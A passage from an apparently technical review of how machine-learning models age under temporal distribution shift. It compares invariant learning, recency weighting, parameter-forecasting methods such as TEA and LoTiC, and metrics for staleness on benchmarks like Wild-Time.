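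That suggests another explanation, which is that stable features may be weak predictors. Suppose one cue gives the right label 95% of the time in the training years and 85% later, while another is right 75% of the time in every period. A method that selects for stability will use the second cue and score 75% on later data. Ordinary training will use the first and score 85%, even though that cue has become less accurate. The invariant model's accuracy doesn't drop between the training years and later years, but it is lower than the ordinary model's in both.

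On the satellite images in *Wild-Time*, IRM seems to have learned features that were stable but weak. Its accuracy fell by only 1.6 points between the training years and the later years, compared with 4.0 for ordinary training, but it started from 46.6% instead of 58.1%. But on paper titles, CORAL's features were neither weak nor stable. It was almost as accurate as ordinary training on the training years, at 53.3% against 53.8%, and then fell by 10.9 points instead of 7.8. This could happen if CORAL gave less weight to recent titles, but nobody has tested that explanation.

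A change in the mix of labels can make CORAL's penalty harmful even when a feature identifies a class perfectly. Suppose a feature equals 1 for every Travel headline and 0 for all others. Travel made up about half of the headlines in 2012 and 2013 and at most about 4% from 2014 onwards, so the feature's average drops from 0.5 to 0.04 between the first window and the last. This adds (0.5 − 0.04)² ≈ 0.21 to CORAL's penalty, and the network can reduce that amount only by recognizing Travel less well. But label shift can't be the main reason for CORAL's failures, because CORAL lost only 0.4 points on headlines in 2022 and lost 3.3 points on CLEAR-10, where every class has the same share in every period.

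Yao and colleagues tested whether the overlap between windows explained the methods' poor results. Neighbouring windows share most of their data, which leaves little difference for a method to learn from. With separate windows, all three methods improved on satellite images, by 0.5 to 4.8 points, and IRM improved by 3.1 points on titles. The other 14 of the 18 scores got worse. Only IRM's score on mortality beat ordinary training, by 0.2 points. Shorter windows also helped on satellite images but hurt on the portraits. The design of the windows affects the scores, but none of the designs they tried made the methods generally better than ordinary training.

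Cutting time too finely causes a different problem. Lin, Zhou and colleagues analysed REx, a relative of IRM that penalizes differences in loss between domains:

Σ_d R_d + λ × variance of the R_d.

Dividing n examples among D domains leaves n/D in each, so the measured losses differ by chance. The total error from chance grows with D²/n, while the useful part of the penalty grows only with D. Once D is on the order of √n, chance can determine which features are selected, and the proof shows that the wrong feature is selected with probability at least one in four.

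The researchers confirmed this on 50,000 coloured digits, a standard test in which colour is a misleading clue to the label. They split the two original domains into more and more small ones without changing the data. With 1,024 domains, IRM scored 50.4% and REx 51.7%, where guessing scores 50%. This is a strong reason for caution about treating every day or week as a domain. It probably doesn't explain the results in *Wild-Time*, where the methods had at most ten windows with many examples in each. For the portraits, √n is about 122, far more than ten.

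In *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization*, Alesiani, Yu and Niepert (2023) point out that IRM assumes access to all domains at the same time, and found that existing methods fail to identify the invariant features when domains arrive one after another. This could hurt IRM when a model is updated period by period and old data is discarded. The problem doesn't apply to a fixed cut, where all the training years are available together.

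The strength of the penalty deserves more attention. Yao and colleagues used λ = 1 for IRM on every dataset and λ = 0.9 for CORAL on all but the hospital records, although the tasks range from two labels to 172. A weaker penalty would have brought both methods closer to ordinary training and so reduced their largest losses. It is less clear that any strength would have put them ahead of ordinary training. On hospital records, Guo and colleagues found that stronger penalties didn't help.

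## Methods that use the order of time

Invariant learning treats the training years as an unordered set. The simplest way to use their order is to favour recent data, assuming that next year will resemble recent years more than distant ones. More ambitious methods try to forecast a model suited to a future year.

### How much history to keep

Suppose a team trains a model on its r most recent periods. More periods mean more data, and the error from limited data typically falls as a/√r, where a is the error with only one period. But older data have drifted further. If each step back in time adds Δ to the error, and the data are on average about r/2 steps old, drift adds about Δr/2. The total is

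error(r) = a/√r + Δr/2.

The error is smallest where the derivative is zero:

−a / (2r^(3/2)) + Δ/2 = 0, which gives r = (a/Δ)^(2/3).

With a = 0.10 and Δ = 0.01, the best number of periods is 10^(2/3), or about 4.6. If the data drift ten times more slowly, so that Δ = 0.001, it is 100^(2/3), or about 21.5. The table shows the error in percentage points for three choices:

| Periods used | Fast drift (Δ = 0.01) | Slow drift (Δ = 0.001) |
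|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 12.2 | 3.2 |

The number of periods to keep doesn't have to be exact. Under fast drift, any number from three to eight comes within 0.6 points of the minimum. But keeping twenty periods when five would be best is worse than keeping only the latest.

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, trace theoretical work on this trade-off back to 1991. In that theory, each example comes from its own slightly different distribution, and r counts examples instead of periods. Long proved in 1998 that the achievable error is of order (νΔ)^(1/3), where Δ limits the change from one example to the next and ν, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. With a = √ν, the minimum of the simple formula has the same form, 1.5 × (νΔ)^(1/3). The constants differ because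 the theory's drift term, rΔ, is twice as large.

In practice, nobody knows Δ. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm works without it, starting with the latest example and repeatedly doubling the window. At each step, it finds the largest difference, across all classifiers in the family, between a classifier's average loss on the latest r examples and on the latest 2r. If chance could explain this difference, it doubles the window again. Otherwise, it stops at r. Mazzetto and Upfal proved that the resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window would give. The constant may be large, since the proof multiplies the error from limited data by 21.

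This guarantee applies only to the distribution at the time of training. In the simple formula, using the model h periods later adds about hΔ to the error, whatever the choice of window r. With Δ = 0.01 and h = 5, that is about five percentage points. Temporal domain generalization tries to reduce this part of the error.

### Learned weights for past periods

A window assumes that the most recent data are the most useful, which fails when old conditions return, as some fashions did in the school portraits. Jeong and colleagues' method, RIDER, instead gives each past period its own weight. It minimizes

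β₁L₁ + β₂L₂ + … + β_K L_K,

where L_k is the average loss on the period k steps before the target, and the weights β_k are at least zero and add up to 1. Jeong and colleagues assume that each period's distribution is a random distortion of a common parent, in which some kinds of example become more frequent and others less. The best weights minimize the sum of two quantities. One is the expected mismatch between the weighted past and the target period. The other is Σ β_k² c_k, where c_k is larger for periods with less data, so that the method doesn't rely too heavily on a few small periods.

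Three common practices are special cases. If limited data is the main problem, pooling everything is best. If drift is the main problem and each distortion partly carries over to the next period, most of the extra weight should go to the latest period. If short-lived fluctuations blur those lasting changes, the weights should decline exponentially with age. For the portraits, the researchers mixed all three patterns and chose the proportions by cross-validation. Over ten periods, for example, an equal mixture of the first two gives the latest period a weight of 0.55 and each of the others 0.05.

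They took networks that Yao and colleagues had trained on portraits up to 1970, kept the internal features, and trained a small new classifier on those features with the learned weights. Average accuracy on the later portraits rose from 80.9% to 84.0% for networks trained the ordinary way (ERM), and from 75.8% to 81.3% for those trained with CORAL. It rose for ten of the eleven methods they tried, by 2.8 points on average over all eleven.

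The 3.1-point gain for ERM is only about 1.5 times its standard error, since each average covers three networks. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, given how many methods improved. The comparison also appears to be with the original networks. If so, some of the gain could come from training a new classifier. Training the same classifier with equal weights would show how much the learned weights contributed.

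Jeong and colleagues tested learned weights on New York taxi rides. The task was to predict how long rides would take in the second half of December 2022, using data from December of 2019, 2020 and 2021. To weight the three years, they looked for the combination of travel speeds from the earlier Novembers that best matched those of November 2022, by pick-up area and time of day. In most of 100 runs on different samples of rides, 2020 got a weight of zero, and 2019 got slightly more than 2021. They suggest that the Covid pandemic had made 2020 unusual and was still affecting traffic in 2021.

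The learned weights gave smaller errors than pooling the three years or using only 2021. The differences were statistically significant, but all the runs predicted the same December, so they are weak evidence of how often the method would do better in other years. The method also needed recent data with known ride times, which someone forecasting several years ahead wouldn't have.

On share-price volatility, learned weights did better than both pooling all the data and using only the latest ten weeks, but no better than ordinary exponential weights (p = 0.57). A simple rule that favours recent data may be enough when change is gradual.

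### Forecasting a model's parameters

Weighting the past can at best reproduce a mixture of past conditions. To go further, researchers fit a model to each period and look for a pattern in how its parameters change. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FreKoo++*, express the difficulty as

θ_t = θ*_t + ε_t,

where θ_t is the list of parameters fitted to period t, θ*_t is the ideal list, and ε_t is an error from limited data and the peculiarities of that period. A forecast should continue the path of θ* without also continuing the noise.

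Gradient interpolation (Nasery et al., 2021) gives the network the date as an extra input. During training, it estimates the output at a nearby date from the rate at which the output changes with the date, and penalizes errors in that estimate. This encourages predictions that change smoothly over time.

DRAIN (2023) trains a recurrent network to predict a model's next set of parameters from the sequence of past ones. To forecast several periods ahead, it feeds its own forecasts back in. Koodos (2024) compresses each set of parameters into a shorter code, learns a linear rule for how the code changes over time, and converts the forecast code back into parameters. Because the rule treats time as continuous, the periods can be unevenly spaced.

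Yu and colleagues object that most such methods assume smooth, gradual change, although many real patterns are cyclical. Their earlier method, FreKoo, separates how the parameters change over time into slow and fast components and forecasts only the slow ones. FreKoo++ learns the components directly, each with its own frequency and rate of growth or decay. This could help with daily or seasonal cycles that repeat many times in the training data, but four years of headlines are too few to establish a cycle that lasts several years.

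The other difficulty is size, since the forecasting network has to process every parameter it predicts. To reduce the size, Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, tried forecasting only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a frozen pretrained network. With DistilBERT, the adapter and classifier had 225,026 trainable parameters. Forecasting the adapter raised the total to 116 million with DRAIN, 466 million with Koodos and 697 million with FreKoo. With larger pretrained networks, all three methods ran out of memory.

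The early methods do well mainly on small problems. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, gradient interpolation scored 96.4% on portraits from after 1993, compared with 88.5% for ERM. On the satellite images, both versions of CLEAR and both text datasets, the researchers had enough computing to apply it only to the final classifier, without its fine-tuning stage, and it scored 3 to 12 points below ERM. They tested DRAIN on data arriving period by period, and it beat plain sequential training on only one of the six real datasets, the satellite images, by 1.1 points. These results are evidence against the reduced versions and don't show how the full methods would do with enough computing.

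### Temporal Experts Averaging

Liu and colleagues' own method, Temporal Experts Averaging (TEA), avoids forecasting every parameter. It forecasts only where the future model should lie relative to past ones, then mixes the past models accordingly:

1. Train a base model on all training periods together with ERM.
2. Fine-tune it on the latest period, then on the one before, and so on back to the earliest. Synaptic intelligence, one of the continual learning safeguards, keeps the changes small. The average of five snapshots from each period is that period's expert.
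3. Subtract the base model's parameters from each expert's, and use principal component analysis to find the few directions in which the experts differ most. Each expert becomes a point with a few coordinates.
4. Extend each coordinate into the future with ARIMA, a standard method for forecasting a series of numbers.
5. Average the experts' parameters, giving more weight to those closer to the forecast point.

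If d_i is the distance from expert i to the forecast point, the expert's weight is

α_i = (d_max − d_i)^s / Σ_j (d_max − d_j)^s,

where d_max is the largest distance and s controls how strongly the average favours the closest experts. With distances of 1, 2 and 3 and s = 1, the weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. With s = 5, which Liu and colleagues used for the portraits and both text datasets, they are 32/33, 1/33 and 0, so the final model is almost entirely the closest expert.

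The forecast thus determines only the mixture of past experts, so the final model can't leave their range. This limit is sensible because TEA has so few points to forecast from. With only four training years of headlines, ARIMA has to forecast each coordinate from four values.

The table gives average accuracy on later periods, in per cent. The "latest expert" is the base model fine-tuned on the last training period.

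| Dataset | ERM | Latest expert alone | All experts, equal weights | TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School portraits | 88.5 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 96.0 |
| Satellite images | 59.8 | 60.5 | 60.5 | 62.5 |
| CLEAR-10 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| CLEAR-100 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| Headlines | 71.5 | 71.3 | 71.4 | 72.1 |
| Paper titles | 52.4 | 54.6 | 53.8 | 55.2 |

TEA outperforms ERM on all six datasets, by 3.2 points on average, and outperforms the latest expert by an average of 1.6 points. The choice of baseline matters most on the portraits, where TEA leads ERM by 7.5 points but the latest expert by only 0.5.

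Some of the remaining gain comes from averaging the experts, which doesn't depend on the order of time. On CLEAR-100, where the photographs hardly drift, averaging them with equal weights raised accuracy by 3.1 points over ERM. The forecast weights added another 0.6 points there and an average of 1.0 point over the six datasets.

Liu and colleagues also shuffled the order of the training periods, which makes the forecast meaningless but leaves the averaging intact. Accuracy fell by 0.5 points on the portraits and 1.6 on the satellite images. These drops are the best available measure of what the order contributes to TEA, though a method without a forecast may achieve the same gain. A fixed rule that halves an expert's weight with each step back in time would also use the order, and comparing it with TEA would show whether ARIMA is necessary.

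In a second set of tests, the data arrived one period at a time. The baseline was a network trained on each period in turn, much like a model that a company keeps updating. TEA, which could store 10% of the old data, beat this baseline on all six datasets, by margins from 0.4 points on headlines to 2.8 points on CLEAR-100. In both settings, TEA increased training time by about a third. W-Diff, another recent method that forecasts only the classifier, took 81 times as long as the baseline.

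### LoTiC

LoTiC, Cai and colleagues' method, goes beyond the range of past models and starts from a problem with LoRA adapters. A LoRA adapter changes a large weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Many different pairs have the same product; for example, doubling B and halving A leaves it unchanged. If researchers train a separate adapter for each year, the numbers in B and A may jump even when the adapted network has barely changed, and the jumps will look like drift in a forecast.

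LoTiC fixes the two matrices and lets only a small core between them change:

1. Freeze a pretrained network and add the update B × F_t × A to each of the chosen weight matrices. B and A are the same for every period, and F_t is an 8 × 8 matrix that depends on the date t.
2. Require the core to follow F_t = exp(tW), where W is another 8 × 8 matrix. Each step forward in time then multiplies the core by the same matrix, exp(W).
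3. Train B, A and W together on all the training periods, using each example's own date.
4. To make predictions for a future period, insert its date into the formula. This requires no new data or training.

If the core were a single number that grew by 10% per period, it would be 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.6 times as large after five periods. A matrix can also rotate by the same angle at each step. With DistilBERT, the rule adds only 1,152 trainable parameters to the adapter.

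Such a rule should do very well when the data follow it. Cai and colleagues tested this with two interlocking crescents of points that turn by 18 degrees per period, training on 15 periods and testing on the next five. With DistilBERT, LoTiC was right 99.4% of the time, ERM 81.5%, and a model trained only on the last training period 87.3%. TEA's score of 78.2% is unsurprising, because no average of past models points in the new direction. The adapter version of Koodos scored 88.1%; it was accurate in the first new period, but then its decision boundary stopped turning.

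The advantage was smaller on real data. The table shows percentage accuracy on later periods, calculated from the published error rates. "Sequential" means updating one adapter on each period in turn.

| Task | Pretrained network | ERM | Sequential | TEA | LoTiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | DINOv2-B | 86.2 | 88.3 | 85.6 | 90.7 |
| Portraits | DINOv2-L | 87.5 | 89.1 | 86.2 | 93.9 |
| Headlines | DistilBERT | 70.8 | 70.9 | 69.9 | 71.6 |
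| Headlines | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 69.3 | 68.2 | 70.3 | 72.1 |
| Headlines | LLaMA-3, 8 billion parameters | 80.7 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 81.0 |
| Paper titles | DistilBERT | 45.9 | 43.1 | 46.6 | 48.2 |
| Paper titles | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 46.8 | 45.5 | 48.9 | 51.6 |
| Paper titles | LLaMA-3, 8 billion parameters | 56.5 | 58.2 | 57.2 | 57.4 |

LoTiC beat ERM in all eight settings and beat sequential updating in seven, by about 2.8 points on average in each comparison. With the largest network, the differences on headlines were within the variation between three seeds, and sequential updating did best on paper titles.

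The portraits are the strongest case, with training years ending in 1969 and test years running to 2013. With DINOv2-L, LoTiC beat its best rival, which had an accuracy of about 90.2%, by 3.7 points. But the result depends on the form of the rule that generates the core. Cai and colleagues also tried a recurrent network and a direct function of the date. With DINOv2-B, these scored 87.1% and 88.5%, about the same as sequential updating or worse. A team in 1969 would have had to choose among the three rules using only older portraits.

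The sequential updating baseline looks weak on paper titles. With DistilBERT it scored 43.1%, below ERM. In the *Wild-Time* comparison, plain fine-tuning of all of DistilBERT scored 50.3% on the same test years, which is also higher than LoTiC's 48.2%. The scores aren't directly comparable, because Cai and colleagues used 170,000 titles instead of two million and trained only adapters. Still, LoTiC's lead over sequential updating on this task may not hold under full training.

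### Forecasting without a look at the future

*Temporal Generalization: A Reality Check* (2025) tests whether past parameters alone are enough to improve on the latest model. Besides four *Wild-Time* datasets, Madaan and colleagues used monthly news from 2012 to 2016 for predicting text and summarizing articles. Their language models were two versions of T5, with 70 million and 770 million parameters. They trained each network on one period after another, saved a copy after each, and again used the latest model as the baseline.

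They compared it with three ways of combining or changing the saved copies. Averaging takes the mean of past copies. Shrinking multiplies all the latest parameters by a number slightly below 1. Extrapolation continues the most recent change:

θ_forecast = θ_t + α(θ_t − θ_(t−1)),

where α is the step size. A step of 1 repeats the last change in full, 0 keeps the latest model, and a negative step goes back towards the previous one.

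Future data can easily slip into such an experiment through the choice of α. Madaan and colleagues chose the value that would have worked best one period earlier, when the current period was still the future. They criticize Time Vectors, a method that reported successful extrapolation of language models, for using unlabelled text from the future and tuning its settings on labelled future examples.

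No method was consistently better than the latest model. The table gives average accuracy on the next several years, in per cent:

| Method | Portraits | Headlines | Titles | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
| Latest model, shrunk | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
| Average of past models | 87.3 | 68.8 | 41.1 | 28.6 |
| Extrapolation | 81.8 | 66.3 | 40.7 | 12.5 |
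| EWC | 92.8 | 70.1 | 43.2 | 18.0 |

Extrapolation was worst on all four datasets, though its satellite score may contain an error, because the published average is lower than the published worst case. EWC beat the latest model by 0.2 points on the portraits, and ERM on all the data so far beat it by 0.5 on satellite images. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

### Why extrapolation failed

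To diagnose the failure on news summaries, Madaan and colleagues let themselves choose α using future data. The best α changed from month to month and was often below 1 or even negative, which means that moving backwards was sometimes better than moving forwards.

This can happen even when the trend is real. Suppose the ideal value of a parameter rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.1 to 2.2, but noise puts the fitted values for the first two periods at 1.9 and 2.3. The fitted change is 0.4, so a full step forecasts 2.7 for the third period, which is 0.5 too high. Keeping the latest fitted value, 2.3, is only 0.1 too high. The best step is −0.25, since 2.3 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 2.2.

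More generally, suppose the ideal value moves by m each period and each fitted value has independent noise with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error for the next period is

(1 − α)²m² + (1 + α)²σ² + α²σ²,

and it is smallest at

α = (m² − σ²) / (m² + 2σ²).

The best step is below 1 whenever there is any noise, and it is negative when the noise is larger than the movement. A full step beats the latest model only if m is more than twice σ. The noise in real networks isn't independent, because each copy starts from the one before, but the calculation shows how little noise can cancel the benefit of a true trend.

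Extrapolation is harder for a neural network than for a single parameter, because different sets of network parameters can produce the same predictions. If one network has two interchangeable hidden units with weights of 1 and 5, another may have learned the same function with weights of 5 and 1. Extrapolating from the first to the second gives weights of 9 and −3, which produce a different function. Madaan and colleagues demonstrated the problem with artificial data whose true parameters followed a smooth curve. Extrapolation worked for a linear model, which has only one best set of parameters, but was much less accurate for a small neural network.

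Starting each network's training from the previous network reduces this problem because it keeps consecutive networks close together. In the researchers' tests, this improved every method, including extrapolation, but none beat the latest model. They also tried learning one typical change from the whole history instead of using only the last change, but that did not beat the latest model either.

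Shrinking the parameters was the only change that did no harm. Repeated fine-tuning makes parameters larger over time, which tends to make a network overconfident. Madaan and colleagues multiplied the parameters of the smaller T5 by 0.957 and those of the larger by 0.988. This reduces a model's confidence but adds no information about how the future will differ. On summaries two years ahead, the smaller model's perplexity fell from 7.66 to 7.59, or about 1%. On the *Wild-Time* datasets, the best factor was 1, which means no shrinking. A plausible reason for the difference is that perplexity penalizes confident mistakes, while accuracy depends only on which label ranks first.

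### How both sets of results can hold

Madaan and colleagues did not test TEA or LoTiC, and they ruled out DRAIN and Koodos as impractical for networks of this size. Their results are strong evidence against simple extrapolation from a series of saved models, but they don't show that methods that build the models differently would fail.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of baseline. A method can improve greatly on ERM just by favouring recent data, which the latest model also does. Liu and colleagues' own results on the portraits also show, like those in the Reality Check, that the latest model is very hard to beat.

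The methods also start from different information. Madaan and colleagues had to build each forecast from the saved copies, without using old data. TEA trains its base model on every period and keeps its experts close to that base, which probably explains why averaging helped TEA but hurt in the Reality Check. LoTiC learns from all periods together in one shared set of coordinates, so it doesn't have to find a trend in separately fitted models. Its pretrained networks may also have been trained on material from the test years, though the methods compared with it in the same table had the same advantage.

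The papers also split the data at different years. Liu and colleagues tested on portraits from after 1993, Cai and colleagues tested on those from after 1969, and Madaan and colleagues averaged over many starting years. The setting can affect whether a method beats ERM. TEA beat ERM by 7.5 points on the portraits in its own paper, but scored 0.6 and 1.3 points below ERM in Cai and colleagues' tests, which used an earlier split and pretrained networks.

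Tuning may explain some of the rest. Cai and colleagues chose their settings on held-out examples from the training years, as Yao and colleagues did for the fixed cut in *Wild-Time*. Liu and colleagues set the sharpness s to 5 for some datasets, 1 for the satellite images and 0.5 for CLEAR, but give no rule for choosing these values. The Reality Check tests each setting on the most recent known period, which is stricter and would work for TEA too.

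Madaan and colleagues point out that without an assumption about how data change, the future can differ from the past in any way, and no method can be best for every possible future. LoTiC assumes that data keep changing by one fixed rule. It beat ERM by 17.9 points on the rotating crescents, where that assumption is true. With the same network, it beat ERM by 0.8 points on headlines, where the site's sections and the news changed irregularly.

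The gains on portraits are more convincing because they were large with both DINOv2 networks and the test covers more than four decades. A fair test of whether forecasting produces these gains would involve running LoTiC and TEA from many starting years, tuning them only on the latest known period, and comparing them with a latest model that had the same pretrained network and the same access to old data.

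## What a falling score measures and which models age fastest

The table below compares the main cases. The first six rows give the drop in percentage points for ordinary training (ERM) in *Wild-Time*. For CLEAR, the drop is how much lower a model trained on the first of ten periods scores when tested on the last. For TiC-CLIP, it is the average difference in score between a model's latest training year and all later years.

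| Data | Years | Drop (points) | Main kinds of drift | Does the loss grow with distance in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School portraits | 1930–2013 | 18.5 | Covariate shift (fashion) | Unevenly, with partial recovery in the 1990s |
| Satellite images | 2002–2017 | 4.0 | Covariate shift, mixed with changes of place | Yes, mostly from 2016 |
| Hospital deaths | 2008–2019 | 18.0 (AUC) | New diagnosis codes, changes in care | Yes, over two blocks |
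| Hospital readmission | 2008–2019 | 11.7 | New diagnosis codes, changes in care | Yes, over two blocks |
| HuffPost headlines | 2012–2018 | 9.0 | Label shift, new topics | Yes, after a large first step |
| arXiv titles | 2007–2022 | 7.8 | New terms, label shift, concept drift | Yes |
| CLEAR photographs | 2007–2014 | 8 | Covariate shift | Slowly |
| TiC-CLIP web pictures | 2014–2022 | 13.3 (retrieval) | New subjects | Unclear from the average |

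CLOC has no comparable figure, because its models keep training on the same stream that tests them.

A larger drop doesn't always mean faster ageing. On average, the later portraits date from 22 years after the training data ends, so a drop of 18.5 points is about 0.8 points per year. The same calculation gives 1.3 points per year for satellite images, 2.2 for paper titles and 4.5 for headlines. By this rough measure, the headline classifier aged more than five times as fast as the portrait classifier. But the losses don't build up evenly, and the headline model lost at least 5.6 points in its first year.

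### Is the model stale, or are the later data harder?

Iovine and colleagues try to separate staleness from difficulty by comparing an old model with an oracle model. Their basic measure is the transfer ratio. In the notation of the accuracy matrix, it is

g(i, j) = R(i, j) / R(j, j), capped at 1.

In the invented matrix from the start of the report, the model from period 1 scores 84 on period 2, where the oracle scores 91, and 78 on period 3, where the oracle scores 92. Its transfer ratios are 0.92 and 0.85, respectively.

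The adaptation score combines the next n periods:

adaptation score = [R(i, i+1) + … + R(i, i+n)] / [R(i+1, i+1) + … + R(i+n, i+n)].

For the same model it is (84 + 78) / (91 + 92), or about 89%.

The stability horizon is the largest number of periods h for which g(i, i+h) is at least δ, a tolerance the user chooses. With δ = 0.9, the invented model has a horizon of one period.

The drift horizon adds up changes in raw accuracy. It starts from S₀ = 0 and uses

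S_h = max(0, S_(h−1) + |R(i, i+h) − R(i, i)| − ε),

where ε is an allowance for random variation. The horizon is the first h at which S_h exceeds a threshold λ. Suppose λ is 15 points. With ε = 0, the invented model's total is 6 after one period and 18 after two, so its drift horizon is two periods. With ε = 2 points, the total reaches only 14 and never crosses the threshold.

### The portraits around 1970

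Iovine and colleagues illustrate the adaptation score with a model that combines self-supervised features and a classifier for streaming data. Around 1970, its accuracy was about 99% on portraits from its own time and 77% on portraits from the following years, but its adaptation score was close to 90%. An oracle would therefore have scored about 77 / 0.90 = 86%. Of the 22 points lost, roughly 13 (from 99 to 86) came from harder portraits and 9 (from 86 to 77) from an outdated model.

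This estimate depends on how good the oracle is. In the early 1970s, *Wild-Time* has only about 470 training portraits and 52 held-out portraits per year. The standard error of an oracle's score for one year is almost 5 points, though averaging over ten years reduces it to about 1.5. A bigger problem is that an oracle trained on too little data scores lower than it would with enough data, which makes the portraits look harder than they are.

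Results from the control model in *Wild-Time*, which was trained on portraits from all years, suggest a much smaller role for difficulty. On the later portraits, it scored only 3.4 points below the ordinarily trained model's score on the training years, so by that estimate difficulty explains at most 3.4 of the 18.5 points. Overlap with the test set probably inflated the control model's score, but it still scored only 78.6% in its worst year, so some years seem to be hard.

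Holzinger and Colletti provide a useful check because they train on all portraits up to each year and test on held-out ones. Their medium-sized convolutional network scored 98.8% on portraits from 1944 when trained up to that year, and 86.8% on portraits from 1978 when trained up to 1978. The 1978 network had far more training data, so a shortage of data can't explain its lower score. But most of its training portraits were from before 1970, so it may have been partly out of date.

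Together, these results suggest that portraits from the 1970s really were harder, but those from later decades mostly were not. That would reconcile the two estimates, since Iovine and colleagues' example covers the years just after 1970 and the control covers everything up to 2013. This difficulty could include labeling mistakes, which would lower even a perfect model's score.

### Where the adaptation score misleads

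The adaptation score can also be low because the older model was poorly trained. Iovine and colleagues report the same lowest accuracy on later portraits, 70.3%, for ordinary training, fine-tuning and EWC, and lowest adaptation scores of about 73%. If both minima come from the same starting year, the oracle scored about 96% on the later portraits, so they weren't hard.

The three methods would agree this closely at the start of the stream, when each has trained on only one year of portraits. If the minimum occurs there, much of the loss comes from how little the first model had learned, rather than from drift or difficulty.

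Each method also has its own oracle, so a method can get a higher adaptation score by having a weaker oracle. On satellite images, fine-tuning was slightly more accurate than synaptic intelligence (SI) in later years (27.1% against 26.8%), but SI had the higher adaptation score (80.1% against 75.9%). Someone choosing a model to deploy should therefore look at accuracy on later data first.

Capping the transfer ratio at 1 also hides cases where an old model beats the oracle, which show that the oracle's score wasn't the best attainable.

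### How long a satellite model lasts

Iovine and colleagues computed both horizons for a fine-tuned satellite model at ten starting years, testing up to six years ahead:

| Measure | Values for the ten starting years | Average (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Stability horizon, δ = 0.6 | 4, 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 6, 6, 6 | 5.1 |
| Drift horizon, λ = 0.15 | 2, 7, 7, 7, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 6.4 |

A tolerance of 0.6 is very generous, because a model counts as reliable while it keeps 60% of the oracle's accuracy, which here can mean being right on only about one image in five. Iovine and colleagues mention 0.9 elsewhere as a possible tolerance, which would give shorter horizons. Four of the ten horizons equal the longest interval tested, so some of those models might have stayed reliable for longer by this definition.

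The definition also misleads when accuracy recovers. Because the horizon is the largest h that meets the tolerance, a model that fails for five years and then recovers gets a long horizon. On the portraits, where fashions returned, this could make a model look reliable for a whole decade even though it failed for part of it.

The average drift horizon is even harder to interpret. A value of 7 means that the total never crossed the threshold, as in eight of the ten cases. The other two crossed it after two years and six years. Iovine and colleagues found averages between 6.0 and 6.7 years for all six methods and interpret them as a common limit to adaptation, but the length of the test window is a simpler explanation.

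The threshold seems to have missed even large losses. A-GEM averaged 16.2% on its own period and 6.9% on later ones, a difference of 9.3 points. Over six years, losses of that size would add up to far more than 15 points unless ε was about 7 points or higher. The drift horizon also counts any change in raw accuracy, including an improvement, and doesn't use the oracle. It therefore can't separate a stale model from harder data, which the new measures were meant to do.

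### When accuracy rises

A model can become outdated even while its score rises. *TabReD* (2024), a benchmark of tabular datasets, reports that a model's predictions on Homecredit Default seem to improve as the test data get later, but argues that a model trained on the test period would have done better still. RoBERTa showed the same pattern on Amazon reviews.

Agarwal and Nenkova measure the two effects separately without an oracle. Their deterioration score is the average change in score when the same model is tested on a later period. Their "adaptation score", which differs from the one above, is the average gain on a fixed test period from training on more recent data. In the invented matrix, the model from period 1 falls from 84 to 78 between periods 2 and 3, a deterioration of 6 points. On period 3, training up to period 2 instead of period 1 raises the score from 78 to 85, a gain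 of 7 points. Both calculations use only models that a team could have had before the test period.

They also warn against relying on a single test year. Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, so tweets from 2018 are longer and contain more names than earlier ones. Testing only on 2018 could greatly exaggerate the usual gain from retraining. They found that tuning settings on data from the test year can also exaggerate the benefit of recent training data.

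### Which networks lose most on the portraits

Holzinger and Colletti compared 21 networks on the portraits. Twelve were trained only on the portraits and came from four families, each in three sizes. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) are plain networks with no built-in structure for handling image layout. Convolutional networks (CNNs) detect local patterns anywhere in the picture, and residual networks (ResNets) add shortcuts between layers. Vision transformers (ViTs) divide the picture into patches and learn which ones to relate. The other nine networks were pretrained image encoders such as DINOv3 and CLIP, which the researchers froze before training a simple classifier on their features.

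Holzinger and Colletti measured decay as mean same-period accuracy minus mean accuracy over all future cells of the accuracy matrix. The smallest MLP lost the least, 7.1 points. The frozen encoders lost 7.9 to 10.4 points, and the two larger CNNs lost 13.7 and 13.9. The researchers conclude that networks that pick up sharp, local details score highest on the period they were trained on but age fastest, because those details are the first to change.

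Maps of which pixels most affected the predictions are consistent with this explanation. As the training data extended from 1950 to 1970, the most influential pixels for the CNN became concentrated around the eyes, while those for the MLP stayed spread across the picture. But the researchers didn't isolate which details caused the errors.

The ranking is less reliable than it looks, because the decay measure can be positive without any drift. Suppose a trained network scores equally well on every test period, but its accuracy improves with more training data. It scores 60% after training on one period, 80% after two and 90% after three. The diagonal of its matrix averages (60 + 80 + 90) / 3 = 76.7%. The future cells are 60, 60 and 80, because the first model is tested on two later periods and the second on only one. They average 66.7%, so the measured decay is 10 points even though the data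 hasn't changed.

Networks that gain most from extra data will therefore tend to show the most decay. A frozen encoder with a small classifier may gain less, so the measure could favour it. Comparing models with the same cutoff year avoids this problem:

| Family | Decay over the whole matrix (points) | Decay, trained up to 1944 (points) | Later accuracy, trained up to 1944 (%) | Decay, trained up to 1978 (points) | Later accuracy, trained up to 1978 (%) |
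|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.1 to 12.7 | 12.4 | 70.0 | −4.8 | 79.0 |
| CNN | 12.3 to 13.9 | 16.7 | 80.3 | −5.3 | 87.1 |
| ResNet | 12.3 to 13.9 | 16.2 | 82.0 | −1.4 | 88.0 |
| ViT | 8.0 to 10.1 | 20.3 | 70.7 | −5.9 | 73.7 |
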